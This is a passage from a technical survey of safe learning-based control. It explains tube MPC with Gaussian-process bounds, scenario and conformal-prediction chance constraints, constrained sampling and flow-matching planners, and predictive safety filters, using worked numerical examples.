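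Here $w(z)$ is the GP error bound at the nominal state $z$, $L_G$ allows for the change in $g$ between the nominal and the real state, $G_M$ converts the bound to the new distance, and $E_M$ covers outside disturbances. If $\rho - L_G = 1$ per second, $G_M w = 0.1$ and $E_M = 0.02$, a radius that starts below 0.12 never exceeds it. If $L_G$ exceeds $\rho$, the radius grows without limit. The equation still ignores the correlation between steps, but contraction bounds the effect of ignoring it.

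With probability at least $1-p$, where the user chooses $p$, the controller is recursively feasible and satisfies the constraints at all times, and its nominal trajectory converges to the target state. The real state converges to a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the tube. The theorem requires a norm bound $B$, bounded disturbances, known limits on the slope of $g$, and a contraction metric. The numerical search for this metric may fail for some nonlinear systems.

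In the example, a simulated quadrotor flies in a vertical plane over a hill, where the air pushed down by its propellers produces an unknown force near the ground. The controller starts with 52 measurements and plans 50 steps of 0.15 s. Koller and colleagues' ellipsoids diverged after about one second, while the new tube stayed bounded over the whole 7.5 s horizon. Learning during the flight brought the quadrotor to the terminal set 6% faster and cut the tracking cost by 9%, compared with the same controller without updates.

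On a laptop, one SQP iteration took 89 ms with updates and 51 ms without them. The solver could run up to 50 iterations per plan, but only one iteration with updates fits in the 150 ms between decisions. Dubied and colleagues also set $\beta = 3$ instead of deriving it from a norm bound, and took the slope limits from the true function, which the designer of a real drone would not know.

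## Chance constraints from sampled scenarios and conformal prediction

Robust tubes require a set that contains every model error, and GP bounds require a limit on an RKHS norm. With enough recorded errors, an engineer needs neither the set nor the limit. If the model's position error stayed below 0.2 m on 95 of 100 recorded drives, it will probably do so on about the same share of similar drives. The scenario approach and conformal prediction make this reasoning precise. Neither needs a formula for the error distribution, but both assume that future errors arise in the same way as the recorded ones.

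### One step or the whole drive

A chance constraint on each time step is weaker than one on the whole trajectory. How much weaker depends on whether failures at different steps occur in the same drives. If each of 20 steps carries a 5% risk, the risk for the whole drive can be anything from 5% to 100%. It is 5% if the same drives fail at every step, for example because some cars have weak brakes. It is 64% if the steps are independent, and 100% if every drive fails at exactly one step.

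The *union bound* covers all these cases, because the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. A designer can therefore limit the risk to 5% over 20 steps by allowing 0.25% at each step. This is much stricter than necessary when the failures coincide.

### Satisfying the constraint for every sample

Suppose an engineer sets one braking distance for a whole fleet of cars. She tests 19 randomly chosen cars and picks the shortest distance in which all 19 can stop. If a 20th car is chosen at random, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 by stopping distance, so it needs a longer distance than the one she set with probability 1/20, or 5%. This probability is an average over possible samples of 19 cars. The chance of drawing a sample for which more than 5% of the fleet needs a longer distance is $0.95^{19} \approx 38\%$. Testing 270 cars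 reduces that chance to below one in a million.

Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The scenario approach to robust control design*, apply this idea to convex problems with many decision variables. A problem is convex if any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable and costs no more than the same mixture of their costs. The method has three steps:

1. Draw $N$ independent samples of whatever is uncertain, such as a sequence of disturbances or a complete model.
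2. Find the cheapest plan that satisfies the constraints for all $N$ samples.
3. Read off the risk from $N$ and the number $d$ of decision variables.

The number $d$ matters because at most $d$ of the samples determine the solution of a convex problem. In the braking example $d$ is 1, and only the worst car matters. A sufficient sample count, as Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, state it, is

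$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a permitted risk, not an error bound. The plan violates the constraints for a new sample with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This guarantee can fail if the $N$ samples are too unrepresentative, but the probability of drawing such samples is at most $\beta$. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the GP factor of the same name.

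A plan with 10 steps and two inputs per step has $d = 20$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the formula gives $40\,(13.82 + 20)$, or 1,353 samples after rounding up. A sharper binomial bound lowers this to about 960. Reducing $\beta$ to $10^{-9}$ adds only 276 samples to the 1,353, while halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the count.

The required number of samples is the same for a constraint on the whole trajectory. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) points out that several convex constraints that must hold together form one convex constraint. If each sample is a full disturbance sequence and the plan has to satisfy the constraints at every step, $\varepsilon$ bounds the probability that the plan violates any constraint at any step, without a union bound.

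If the samples are braking rates from a fleet, the 5% refers to cars, so one car in twenty may be unable to stop in the chosen distance, and that car will fail on every stop. For a single machine, the engineer has to invent the distribution from which to draw models. Prajapat and colleagues' theorem for GP samples avoids this problem.

### Scenarios in a controller that replans

A predictive controller applies only the first input of each plan, so it doesn't need a guarantee for the remaining ones. Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013), in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, use this to reduce the sample count for linear systems. They draw fresh scenarios at every step and show that the next state violates the constraints with an average probability of at most

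$$\frac{\rho}{N+1},$$

where $\rho$ is at most the number of inputs, however long the horizon.

In their simulation, $\rho = 2$ and the permitted violation rate was 10%, so 19 scenarios sufficed. The state violated the constraints in 9.87% of 10,000 steps. Earlier scenario controllers needed about 400 samples on the same problem and violated the constraints only about 0.05% of the time, so they were far more cautious than required.

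The bound of 10% is an average over draws of the scenarios. With 19 scenarios, there is a chance of up to 8% that a single draw gives a violation probability above 20% at that step. Because the controller draws new scenarios each time, bad draws average out over a long run. Schildbach and colleagues have in mind buildings, where a room may occasionally be too cold, and wind turbines, where occasional high loads shorten the life of the blades only slightly. Limiting the share of time in violation is of little use in applications where a single violation means a crash.

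The theorem also assumes that a feasible plan exists at every step and that the disturbances are independent from step to step. A fixed model error breaks the independence assumption. If the controller samples braking rates from the fleet but is driving a car with unusually weak brakes, the error is the same at every step, and the violation rate for that car can be far above 10%.

Zieglmeier and colleagues collect their scenarios from the controller's prediction errors during operation, so the samples also reflect errors in the learned predictor. At each planning step, the controller draws random errors from a buffer and adds them to its prediction. In simulations of a Boeing 747 and a two-tank system, this considerably reduced constraint violations. But the size of the buffer limits how much information the scenarios contain about the real system, because 1,353 draws from 100 stored errors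 are not 1,353 independent observations.

### Why non-convex problems get their risk figure late

Planning is non-convex when a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, because the average of the two routes goes through the obstacle. Learned neural dynamics usually make the planning problem non-convex even in open space. In a non-convex problem, the number of samples that determine the solution can exceed $d$.

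For example, suppose a robot must cross a corridor as close to the door as possible, and each sampled pedestrian blocks a one-metre stretch. If ten samples block the first ten metres without overlapping, the robot has to cross at 10 m. Removing any one of them would open a closer crossing, so all ten samples determine the solution, even though the problem has only one decision variable.

This number is known only after the problem is solved. Garatti and Campi (2021), in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, call it the *complexity* and derive an interval for the risk that is centred on the complexity divided by $N$. With 1,353 samples, a complexity of 20 gives an interval around 1.5%, and a complexity of 100 gives one around 7.4%. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extend the theory to non-convex problems and to decisions that do not come from optimisation.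 An engineer who finds the risk too high can draw more samples and solve again, but a controller that has to act within 50 ms rarely has time to do so.

### Turning held-out errors into a margin

Conformal prediction uses the samples before planning starts. It condenses them into one error bound, which any planner can use as a margin, so it doesn't matter whether the planning problem is convex. The engineer trains the model on one part of the data and keeps the rest as a *calibration set*. A *score* measures how wrong the model is on each calibration case, for example the distance between the predicted and the actual position. With $n$ scores in ascending order and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the bound is the $p$-th smallest score, where

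$$p = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

For 199 calibration errors and 95% coverage, $p = 200 \cdot 0.95 = 190$, so the bound is the 190th smallest error. The new error is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks, and it exceeds the bound only if it is among the ten largest, which has probability $10/200 = 5\%$.

This argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the calibration scores and the new score would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The 95% is again an average over calibration sets. For a given set of 199 independent errors, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about 1.5 percentage points.

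A planner needs the bound to hold at all steps simultaneously. Splitting a 5% failure probability over 20 steps with the union bound requires 99.75% coverage at each step. With fewer than 399 calibration trajectories, $p$ is then larger than $n$ and the bound is infinite. With exactly 399, the bound at each step is the largest calibration error at that step, so a single unusual trajectory can determine it.

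A single score for the whole trajectory avoids the split:

$$S = \max_{k \le T} \frac{\|x_k - \hat{x}_k\|}{s_k} .$$

If $C$ is the 190th smallest of 199 such scores, then with 95% probability the error is at most $C s_k$ at every step $k$. The weights $s_k$ let the margin grow along the horizon. Without them, a typical error of 0.8 m at step 20 would force a margin of about the same size at step 1, where the error may be only 0.05 m. The designer must fix the weights without using the calibration scores. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a weighted score of this kind, from Cleaveland and colleagues, because it gives tighter bounds than the union bound at the same coverage.

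### A car among pedestrians

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses conformal bounds in a predictive controller. A neural network predicts where pedestrians will walk, and the controller keeps the vehicle away from a disc around each predicted position. If the controller finds a feasible plan at every step, the guarantee depends only on the one-step predictions staying within their bounds, because the controller replans before relying on later ones.

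In their first test, they calibrated on 2,000 simulated trajectories and split the 5% allowed failure probability over 20 steps. Of 500 new trajectories, 498 stayed within the bounds at every step. This 99.6% coverage is well above the required 95%, probably in part because the union bound is conservative.

They then simulated a car at an intersection with four pedestrians and recorded one safety violation in 100 runs. This is a good result, but their theorem doesn't cover it. They had few calibration trajectories, so they split the 5% over only 30 steps. Each run had 60 steps, so the union bound allows a 10% risk for the full run. They also let the controller violate the margin at a penalty, because the simulated car didn't follow the planner's simple vehicle model.

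### When the planner changes the data

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's behaviour does not affect how the pedestrians walk. They acknowledge that this assumption fails when a robot gets too close to someone. The problem is more direct with a learned model of the robot's own dynamics, because the planner chooses the states and inputs at which the model has to be accurate.

A bound calibrated on drives at 10 m/s may not hold for a planner that tends to choose 20 m/s. Even at speeds covered by the calibration data, errors can exceed the bound far more often than expected, because the planner tends to choose plans that look better under the model than they are. Suppose it compares 20 plans, and each independently has a 5% chance of an error above the bound. If it always chooses a plan with such an error when there is one, it will exceed the bound in 64% of cases.

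Errors within a run are also related. Ten 200-step drives give 2,000 errors, but if each drive was on a different road surface, the data cover only ten surfaces. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) notes that time series easily violate exchangeability for this reason.

### Calibrating on whole problems

Exchangeability can hold between episodes even if it fails between steps. The engineer can keep the controller fixed, run it on fresh episodes, and use one score per episode to calibrate a new bound. But the new bound changes the controller, which then visits different states. If the bound shrinks, for example, the car drives closer to pedestrians, who react differently, and the calibration is out of date. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this by recalibrating between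 policy updates with a form of conformal prediction that tolerates some distribution shift.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) makes the score independent of the planner's choice. It treats each planning problem, with its obstacles, start and goal, as one calibration case. The score of a case is the largest deviation between the predicted and true trajectories over all plans that solve the problem according to the model. A bound on this score therefore covers whichever of these plans the planner picks.

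Nobody can execute all feasible plans, so the experiments used ten plans for each of 100 calibration problems. A neural network predicted the motion of a simulated quadrotor subject to random disturbances. With a 90% target, every plan the planner returned reached the goal without a collision. Planning with the same network but no margin succeeded in about 55% of cases.

This result has three limitations. First, the ten plans may not include the worst one, and a planner that optimises harder than the one tested is more likely to find it. Second, the guarantee also counts problems for which the planner finds no plan. If it found plans for only half the problems, a 10% failure rate over all problems could mean that 20% of the executed plans fail. The quadrotor planner's success rate stayed high, however. Third, the calibration requires executing 1,000 plans without any margin. At a success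 rate near 55%, a real drone would crash or miss its goal many times before the engineer had a bound.

### Allowing for a limited shift

Another option is to assume the shift is small. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the distribution of scores in deployment is within a distance $\tau$ of the calibration distribution, coverage falls by at most $\tau$. An engineer who expects $\tau \le 0.03$ can therefore calibrate for 98% and still have 95%. Lindemann and colleagues suggest a robust version of conformal prediction that does the same for a broader family of distances. With either method, the engineer has to assume a size for the shift without being able to measure it in advance.

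Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, make the allowance depend on where the plan goes. Their robust predictive controller gives each calibration error a weight that decreases with its distance from the planned state and input. The coverage is then at least

$$1 - \alpha - \sum_i \tilde{w}_i\, d_i,$$

where $\tilde{w}_i$ is the normalised weight of calibration case $i$ and $d_i$ measures how much the score distribution changes between that case and the planned point. If the weights decrease quickly, the sum is small, but few cases count and the bound can become infinite. If they decrease slowly, the bound is finite but relies on distant data. To limit the sum, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that $d_i$ grows at most in proportion to distance. This is a Lipschitz assumption again, now about the distribution of errors instead of the dynamics.

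They split a 10% risk over 15 steps, which requires 99.33% coverage at each step. Coverage exceeded this value when a simulated car stayed within the region of its training data. They then placed the whole task outside that region and changed how the car steers there. The first errors fell outside the bound, and coverage recovered only as the controller added new measurements to the calibration set. It recovered faster with a smaller initial calibration set because the old data had less influence.

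In another test, every route had to cross an unfamiliar region. Their method failed in none of ten runs, a version with a fixed-shape bound failed in one, and a controller without margins failed in two. Ten runs are too few to tell whether these failure rates differ. The difference was larger for a simulated quadcopter with 12 states, which succeeded in eight of ten runs with their method and in four without margins.

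Replanning also weakens the guarantee, because each new plan adds at least 0.67 percentage points to the permitted risk. After 150 plans, the theorem no longer guarantees anything. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies conformal bounds to predictions in the latent space of a world model.

### Correcting the bound during operation

*Adaptive conformal inference* makes no assumption about the shift. It adjusts the miss rate $\alpha_t$ that sets the current bound after every step:

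$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With a target of $\alpha = 0.05$ and a step size of $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.05 to 0.0405. With 199 calibration errors, the bound then moves from the 190th to the 192nd smallest. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. When $\alpha_t$ is close to zero, the bound is infinite and no miss can occur, so $\alpha_t$ never falls much below zero. In this example, the number of misses over $T$ steps therefore exceeds $0.05\,T$ by at most six, however the errors behave. But the planner has no feasible plan when the bound is infinite, and the method still counts those steps as hits.

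The guarantee covers only the average over a long run, like the time-average limit of Schildbach and colleagues. Episode calibration and the allowance for a limited shift instead bound the probability of failure in the next episode or plan, if their assumptions hold. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses adaptive regions around moving agents to build *shields*, which block unsafe actions during planning.

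A long period without misses makes such a region dangerously small. After 900 such steps, $\alpha_t$ in the example has risen to 0.5, and the bound is only the median calibration error. If the road then turns icy, the errors can exceed the bound more than 50 times in a row before it becomes infinite. The car may hit something on the first of those steps, even though the miss rate over the whole drive is still only about 5.5%.

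## Sampling-based planners that enforce constraints on neural models

Planning with a neural network is usually a non-convex problem, and a gradient-based solver can get stuck at a poor plan. Sampling-based planners avoid this by drawing hundreds or thousands of random input sequences, simulating each one with the learned model, and moving the search toward those that performed well. The objective function can have any form, including one that jumps at the edge of an obstacle, and a graphics processor can run the simulations in parallel. But the basic search can still return an unsafe plan, so the designer has to build in the constraints.

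### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches with a Gaussian distribution over input sequences:

1. Draw $N$ sequences from a Gaussian that has its own mean and variance for every planned input.
2. Simulate each sequence with the learned model and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Keep the $k$ best sequences, the *elites*.
4. Set the means and variances to those of the elites and go back to step 1.

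The search stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the variances become small. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses 500 samples per round, 12 elites, plans of eight steps and about eight rounds, so the controller compares up to 4,000 plans before it applies each input.

### Model predictive path integral control

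Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages over all samples instead of selecting elites. It starts from a plan $v_0,\dots,v_{K-1}$, usually the previous one, and adds random noise $\epsilon^m_k$ to create $M$ variations. If variation $m$ has the total cost $S^m$, the weights and the new plan are, as Yin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral*, write them,

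$$\omega^m = \exp\left(-\frac{S^m - \min_j S^j}{\lambda}\right), \qquad v_k^+ = v_k + \frac{\sum_m \omega^m \epsilon^m_k}{\sum_m \omega^m} .$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly the average favors low-cost variations. Suppose three variations change the steering by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 and have costs of 10, 11 and 15. With $\lambda = 1$, their relative weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.007, and the plan's steering changes by 0.12.

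### Particles and ensembles

Both methods score each plan, but a single simulation ignores the model's uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard remedy, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). Each network in an ensemble predicts a distribution over the next state. The width of that distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between networks represents epistemic uncertainty. The planner makes copies of the current state, called *particles*, and at every step draws each particle's next state from one network's prediction. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), which builds on PETS, scores each particle on its whole trajectory.

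In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each particle keeps the same network for the whole plan. Each network represents one possible version of the fixed dynamics. Switching networks at random at every step would treat a fixed error as new noise each time, and the particles would spread too little.

Chua and colleagues reported that PETS matched model-free methods on several tasks. On a simulated running robot, it needed 8 times fewer samples than one such method and 125 times fewer than another. But PETS scores a plan by averaging over particles, so a rare crash can have little effect on the score. If one particle in 20 crashes and the penalty for a crash is 100, the average penalty rises by only 5.

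### Plans that look safe by chance

A stricter planner could reject any plan for which even one particle crashes. Suppose a plan crashes with probability 10% and the planner tests it with 20 independent particles. All 20 miss the danger with probability

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12 .$$

Among 500 such plans, about 61 therefore look perfectly safe, and the optimiser picks from them.

Selection makes this worse when risky plans have higher rewards. Suppose that 400 of 500 samples take a slow, safe route and 100 take a shortcut with a 10% crash risk. The test rejects nearly 90% of the shortcuts, so about 12 pass. Because their rewards are higher, these can fill all 12 elite places. The next round then draws mostly shortcuts, of which about 61 pass, and the search converges on the shortcut.

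Even for a single plan chosen in advance, zero crashes in 20 particles show only that the risk is below about 14%, with 95% confidence, because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. To be 95% sure that none of 500 plans with a 10% risk passes, the planner needs 88 particles per plan, or 917 if the risk is 1%. Retesting only the winning plan with fresh particles takes less computation, since 29 particles without a crash show with 95% confidence that its risk is below 10%. However, a planner that keeps retesting new winners until one passes reintroduces the selection problem.

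All of these figures describe the risk under the learned model. Extra particles don't add networks, so they can't reveal a danger that no network in the ensemble predicts. If 10% of the networks that training might produce would predict the crash, an ensemble of five has a $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ chance of containing none of them.

### Penalties and rankings

The easiest way to include a constraint is to subtract a large penalty from the reward of any plan that violates it. The designer then has to balance the penalty against the reward. In MPPI, the penalty has no effect if it is the same for every sample, because the sample weights depend only on cost differences. The weighted average of safe samples can also be unsafe if they pass an obstacle on different sides.

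Liu and colleagues' robust cross-entropy method keeps safety and reward separate. A sample's reward is the average over the ensemble, but its safety cost at each step is the highest that any network predicts. The planner removes every sample with a predicted violation and ranks the rest by reward. If no sample is feasible, it takes those with the lowest safety cost. It then returns the best individual sample, which avoids the averaging problem in MPPI.

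Ranking also affects where the planner samples next. Suppose the robot is close to a hazard and only four samples are safe. With 12 elites, a penalty method includes at least eight unsafe samples in the new mean, which shifts the next round of samples toward the hazard. The robust method computes the mean from only the four safe samples.

When no plan is feasible, a discount factor of 0.4 per step gives earlier violations more weight. A violation at the first step outweighs violations at all later steps combined, since $0.4 + 0.16 + \dots < 0.67$. This gives the controller more time to find a safe plan, but may lead it into a longer violation later. The method does not guarantee safety, and it relies on four or five networks to predict the motion and a learned classifier to recognise unsafe states.

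### Barrier conditions and repair

Yin and colleagues add a barrier function so that the planner can work with a shorter horizon. For a racing car at a distance $e$ from the centre of a track with half-width $w$, they use $h = w^2 - e^2$ and require

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge \alpha\, h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1 .$$

If this holds at every step, $h$ never becomes negative and the car stays on the track. With $w = 1$ m and $\alpha = 0.9$, a car 0.6 m from the centre can move at most 5 cm outward in the next step, and a car 0.95 m from the centre can move at most 0.5 cm.

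Shield-MPPI uses the condition twice. It first penalizes each sample in proportion to its violation. A repair step then adjusts the first inputs of the averaged plan along the gradient of the remaining violation.

Yin and colleagues prove invariance for input sequences that satisfy the condition, but the algorithm doesn't always find one. The repair, which they describe as a heuristic, runs for a fixed number of gradient steps. A suitable input may not exist, because $h$ depends only on position. If a car near the edge is already sliding outward fast, no steering input can stop it within one step. Shield-MPPI therefore has no unconditional guarantee, even with an exact model. Their model is a conventional set of vehicle equations, but a neural network could replace it because the repair only needs gradients.

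### Constraining generated trajectories

A generative planner learns what good trajectories look like and produces whole plans directly. In *flow matching*, a network learns a velocity field $F$ from expert trajectories that turns noise into a plan. The planner fills a trajectory $\tau$ of states and inputs with random numbers, then moves them along $F$ from flow time $t=0$ to $t=1$. Flow time measures progress in generating the plan, not time in the physical system.

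Huang, Lederer and colleagues (2026), in *SAD-Flower*, add a correction $\nu_t$ to this motion:

$$\dot\tau_t = F(\tau_t,t) + \nu_t .$$

From a chosen flow time $T_0$ onward, the planner computes the smallest correction that satisfies

$$\dot h_j \ge -\varphi(t)\,h_j, \qquad \dot V \le -\varphi(t)\,V, \qquad \varphi(t) = \frac{c}{(1-t)^2} .$$

Each $h_j$ is the signed distance of one planned state or input from its limit. The Lyapunov function $V$ is half the sum of squared gaps between each planned state and the state the dynamics predict from the previous one. Because $\varphi$ grows without limit, the violations have to disappear before generation ends. For $c = 0.5$ and $T_0 = 0.5$, $V$ falls to at most 2% of its starting value by $t = 0.9$. The early phase has no corrections, so the plan can take a realistic shape first.

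Their theorem guarantees a plan that satisfies the state limits, the input limits and the dynamics, provided that the small optimisation problem for $\nu_t$ always has a solution, as it did throughout their experiments. If the dynamics are a learned model, the plan is guaranteed to be consistent only with that model. Their lemma bounds the gap between true and planned states by the radius $\xi$ of an open-loop tube. With a one-step error of at most $\zeta = 0.01$ and a Lipschitz constant of 1.1 for the model, $\xi$ is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50.

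Huang and colleagues propose a robust barrier condition with a margin proportional to $\xi$. As printed, the condition subtracts the margin from the right-hand side, which makes it easier to satisfy, but a robust condition has to add the margin. Even with the correct sign, the guarantee holds for the real system only if $\zeta$ is valid and the horizon is short enough.

### Violations and returns

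Huang and colleagues tested SAD-Flower on a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop forward while keeping its torso below a height limit. The planners were trained without this limit. The table shows the average size of the largest violation in a plan, not the share of plans with a violation. SafeDiffuser and DPCC are earlier methods that correct trajectories while a diffusion model generates them. Rejection sampling generates many plans and discards those that violate a limit.

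| | Height violation | Input violation | Inconsistency with dynamics | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD-Flower | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| DPCC | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Flow matching, no constraints | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 1.02 |

Rejection sampling does badly because a model trained without the limit may not generate any plan that satisfies it. SAD-Flower lost little reward here, but lowering the limit from 1.6 to 1.4 cut its reward from 0.93 to 0.26. On a simulated robot hand with 30 inputs, where the limits conflicted less with the task, SAD-Flower removed all violations and scored 1.05, compared with 1.07 for unconstrained flow matching.

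SAD-Flower still had zero violations when the hopping robot's dynamics model was trained on 1% of the data set, but violations reached 0.07 with 0.1%. The method is slow for a controller that replans. Each generation step took about 0.06 s, and the plans needed about 100 steps to be practically consistent with the dynamics, so each plan took roughly 6 s.

In Yin and colleagues' racing simulations with random disturbances and a deliberately poor cost function, ordinary MPPI crashed in 46% of runs and Shield-MPPI in 2%. Shield-MPPI was also slightly faster, at 5.0 m/s versus 4.9 m/s. A hypothetical MPPI that predicted the next state perfectly still crashed in 31% of runs. Most of the crashes in this test therefore came from how the planner handled the constraint, not from prediction error. On a real one-fifth-scale car, Shield-MPPI with only 20 samples averaged 4.6 m/s on a track with added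 disturbances, and they observed no collisions.

Liu and colleagues compared their ranking method with a penalty version of the cross-entropy method that used the same learned models. In the tasks, simulated robots had to reach goals among hazards. Over the first 10,000 training steps, the ranking method led to between 69% and 93% fewer violations, with 231 instead of 746 in the hardest task for a simpler robot and 7 instead of 104 in the easiest task for a car-like robot. Its rewards were slightly lower. The robots began with no knowledge of the hazards, so they could learn about them only by violating the constraints.

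### Trees that stay near the training data

A planner can also restrict its search to a region where it has an error bound. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, do this for deterministic systems. Let $L$ now be a Lipschitz constant of the model's *error*, $b$ the largest distance from any point of the region to the nearest training point, and $e$ the largest error on the training data. Everywhere in the region, the error is then at most

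$$\varepsilon = L\,b + e .$$

In the one-dimensional illustration, $L = 0.19$, $b = 0.36$ and $e = 0.12$ give $\varepsilon \approx 0.19$. The region consists of balls of radius $r$ around the training points, which are state-input pairs. If $L < 1$ and $r > e/(1-L)$, a planned pair within $r - \varepsilon$ of a training point is at least $\varepsilon$ inside the region.

The planner grows a tree of reachable states from the start:

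1. Draw a random state near the training data and find the closest state in the tree.
2. Try a number of random inputs from there and predict the next state for each.
3. Discard an input if it leads too far from the data, if an obstacle lies within $\varepsilon$ of the predicted state, or if the controller could not correct an error of size $\varepsilon$ at the next step.
4. Add the remaining state that is closest to the goal, and repeat until a branch reaches the goal.

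During execution, the controller measures the real state and solves for the input that, according to the model, leads exactly to the next planned state. The real system misses that state by at most $\varepsilon$, regardless of the previous miss, so errors don't accumulate along the plan. The false-safe selection problem does not arise either, because the bound covers the entire region at once, no matter how many branches the planner compares.

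This planner's guarantee for the real system holds with a probability that depends on three estimated Lipschitz constants. To estimate each constant, Knuth and colleagues measure the steepest slope in each of many batches of samples, fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, and add a margin to the distribution's estimated upper limit. Each estimate is meant to be at least as large as the true constant with 97.5% probability, which gives about 93% for all three together. The underlying theorem holds only as the batches become infinitely large. If an estimate is too low, every plan relies on the same invalid bound.

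In simulation, a quadrotor flew through an obstacle course 500 times without a collision. A tree planner with the same model but no restriction to the region produced plans that the quadrotor could not follow, and it collided. A robot arm with seven joints completed 20 plans without a collision, and its largest deviation was 0.107, just within the bound of 0.111. However, the arm's collision checks used random samples, so they could have missed an obstacle.

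The correction step requires at least as many inputs as states. This excludes the car in front of the wall, which has two states and one input, and most real quadrotors. The simulated quadrotor had six states and six inputs. The method also requires a lot of data. The quadrotor experiment used ten million transitions of 0.1 s each, or more than eleven days of motion.

*Pixels to Proofs* also restricts planning to a region around the data, but uses robust predictive control instead of a tree. It fits an ellipsoid to the calibration states and requires the whole reachable set to stay inside it. The method replaces the Lipschitz assumption with exchangeability, but the planner can still violate exchangeability by choosing states within the ellipsoid that are rare in the calibration data.

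## Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter lets a task policy choose the input and plans only to check whether the system could still reach safety after applying it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) formulated such a filter for nonlinear systems with a learned model in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. Their filter works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

### The closest input with a way back

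Let $u^{\text{task}}$ be the input that the task policy proposes in state $x_k$. The filter solves

$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \|u^{\text{task}} - v_0\|$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad z_0 = x_k,\quad z_{i+1} = \hat f(z_i,v_i),\quad z_i \in \bar{\mathcal{X}}_i,\quad v_i \in \bar{\mathcal{U}}_i,\quad \mathcal{E}(z_i,v_i) \subseteq \bar{\mathcal{E}}_i,\quad z_N \in \bar{\mathcal{X}}_f,$$

and applies $v_0$. The bars mark tightened constraints, as in tube MPC. The set $\mathcal{E}(z,v)$ contains the errors that the model could make at a given state and input, and $\bar{\mathcal{E}}_i$ contains the errors that the filter tolerates, so the backup plan has to stay where the model is good enough.

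The objective involves only the first input. If some backup plan starts with $u^{\text{task}}$, the minimum is zero and the filter applies $u^{\text{task}}$ unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the nearest input that starts a backup plan. As Wabersich and colleagues point out, the system normally never executes the rest of the plan, because the filter computes a new one at the next step. The backup plan can therefore be something much simpler than the task, such as braking to a stop.

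Suppose the car is 13 m from the wall at 10 m/s, its braking rate is somewhere between 4 and 6 m/s², and the policy proposes to coast for 0.1 s. Coasting leaves the car 12 m from the wall, but in the worst case it needs 12.5 m to stop. No backup plan could then guarantee that the car stops before the wall, so the filter must brake now.

It doesn't have to brake fully, though. If it uses a fraction $b$ of the full force for 0.1 s, the worst-case speed afterwards is $10 - 0.4b$ and the remaining distance is $12 + 0.02b$. The car can still stop if

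$$\frac{(10-0.4b)^2}{2\cdot 4} \le 12 + 0.02b,$$

which requires $b \ge 0.495$. The filter applies about half the available force, the safe input closest to coasting.

A filter that assumes the nominal braking rate of 5 m/s² calculates a stopping distance of 10 m and passes the input. It lets the car coast for two more steps, until the wall is exactly 10 m away, and then brakes fully. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. The crash became unavoidable when the filter passed the first input.

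### Following the last valid plan

The filter may find no plan at some step even though it found one a step earlier. Standard MPC rules this out with an invariant terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger require only a terminal controller that keeps the system within its constraints from any state in the terminal set, even if the system leaves the set. In their pendulum example, the terminal set contains hanging positions within 30° of vertical, with speeds of up to 30° per second, and the terminal controller applies no torque. A pendulum at 30° that is still moving outward swings a little farther and leaves the set, without coming near the 60° limit on that side. The filter is then not guaranteed to be able to extend the old plan by one step.

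The filter handles this with a fallback rule:

1. Solve the problem with the full horizon $N$. If a solution exists, apply its first input.
2. If not, and the last success was $j < N$ steps ago, solve the problem with the shorter horizon $N-j$ and apply the first input of that solution.
3. If $N$ steps have passed without a full-length plan, the system has reached the terminal set. Apply the terminal controller.

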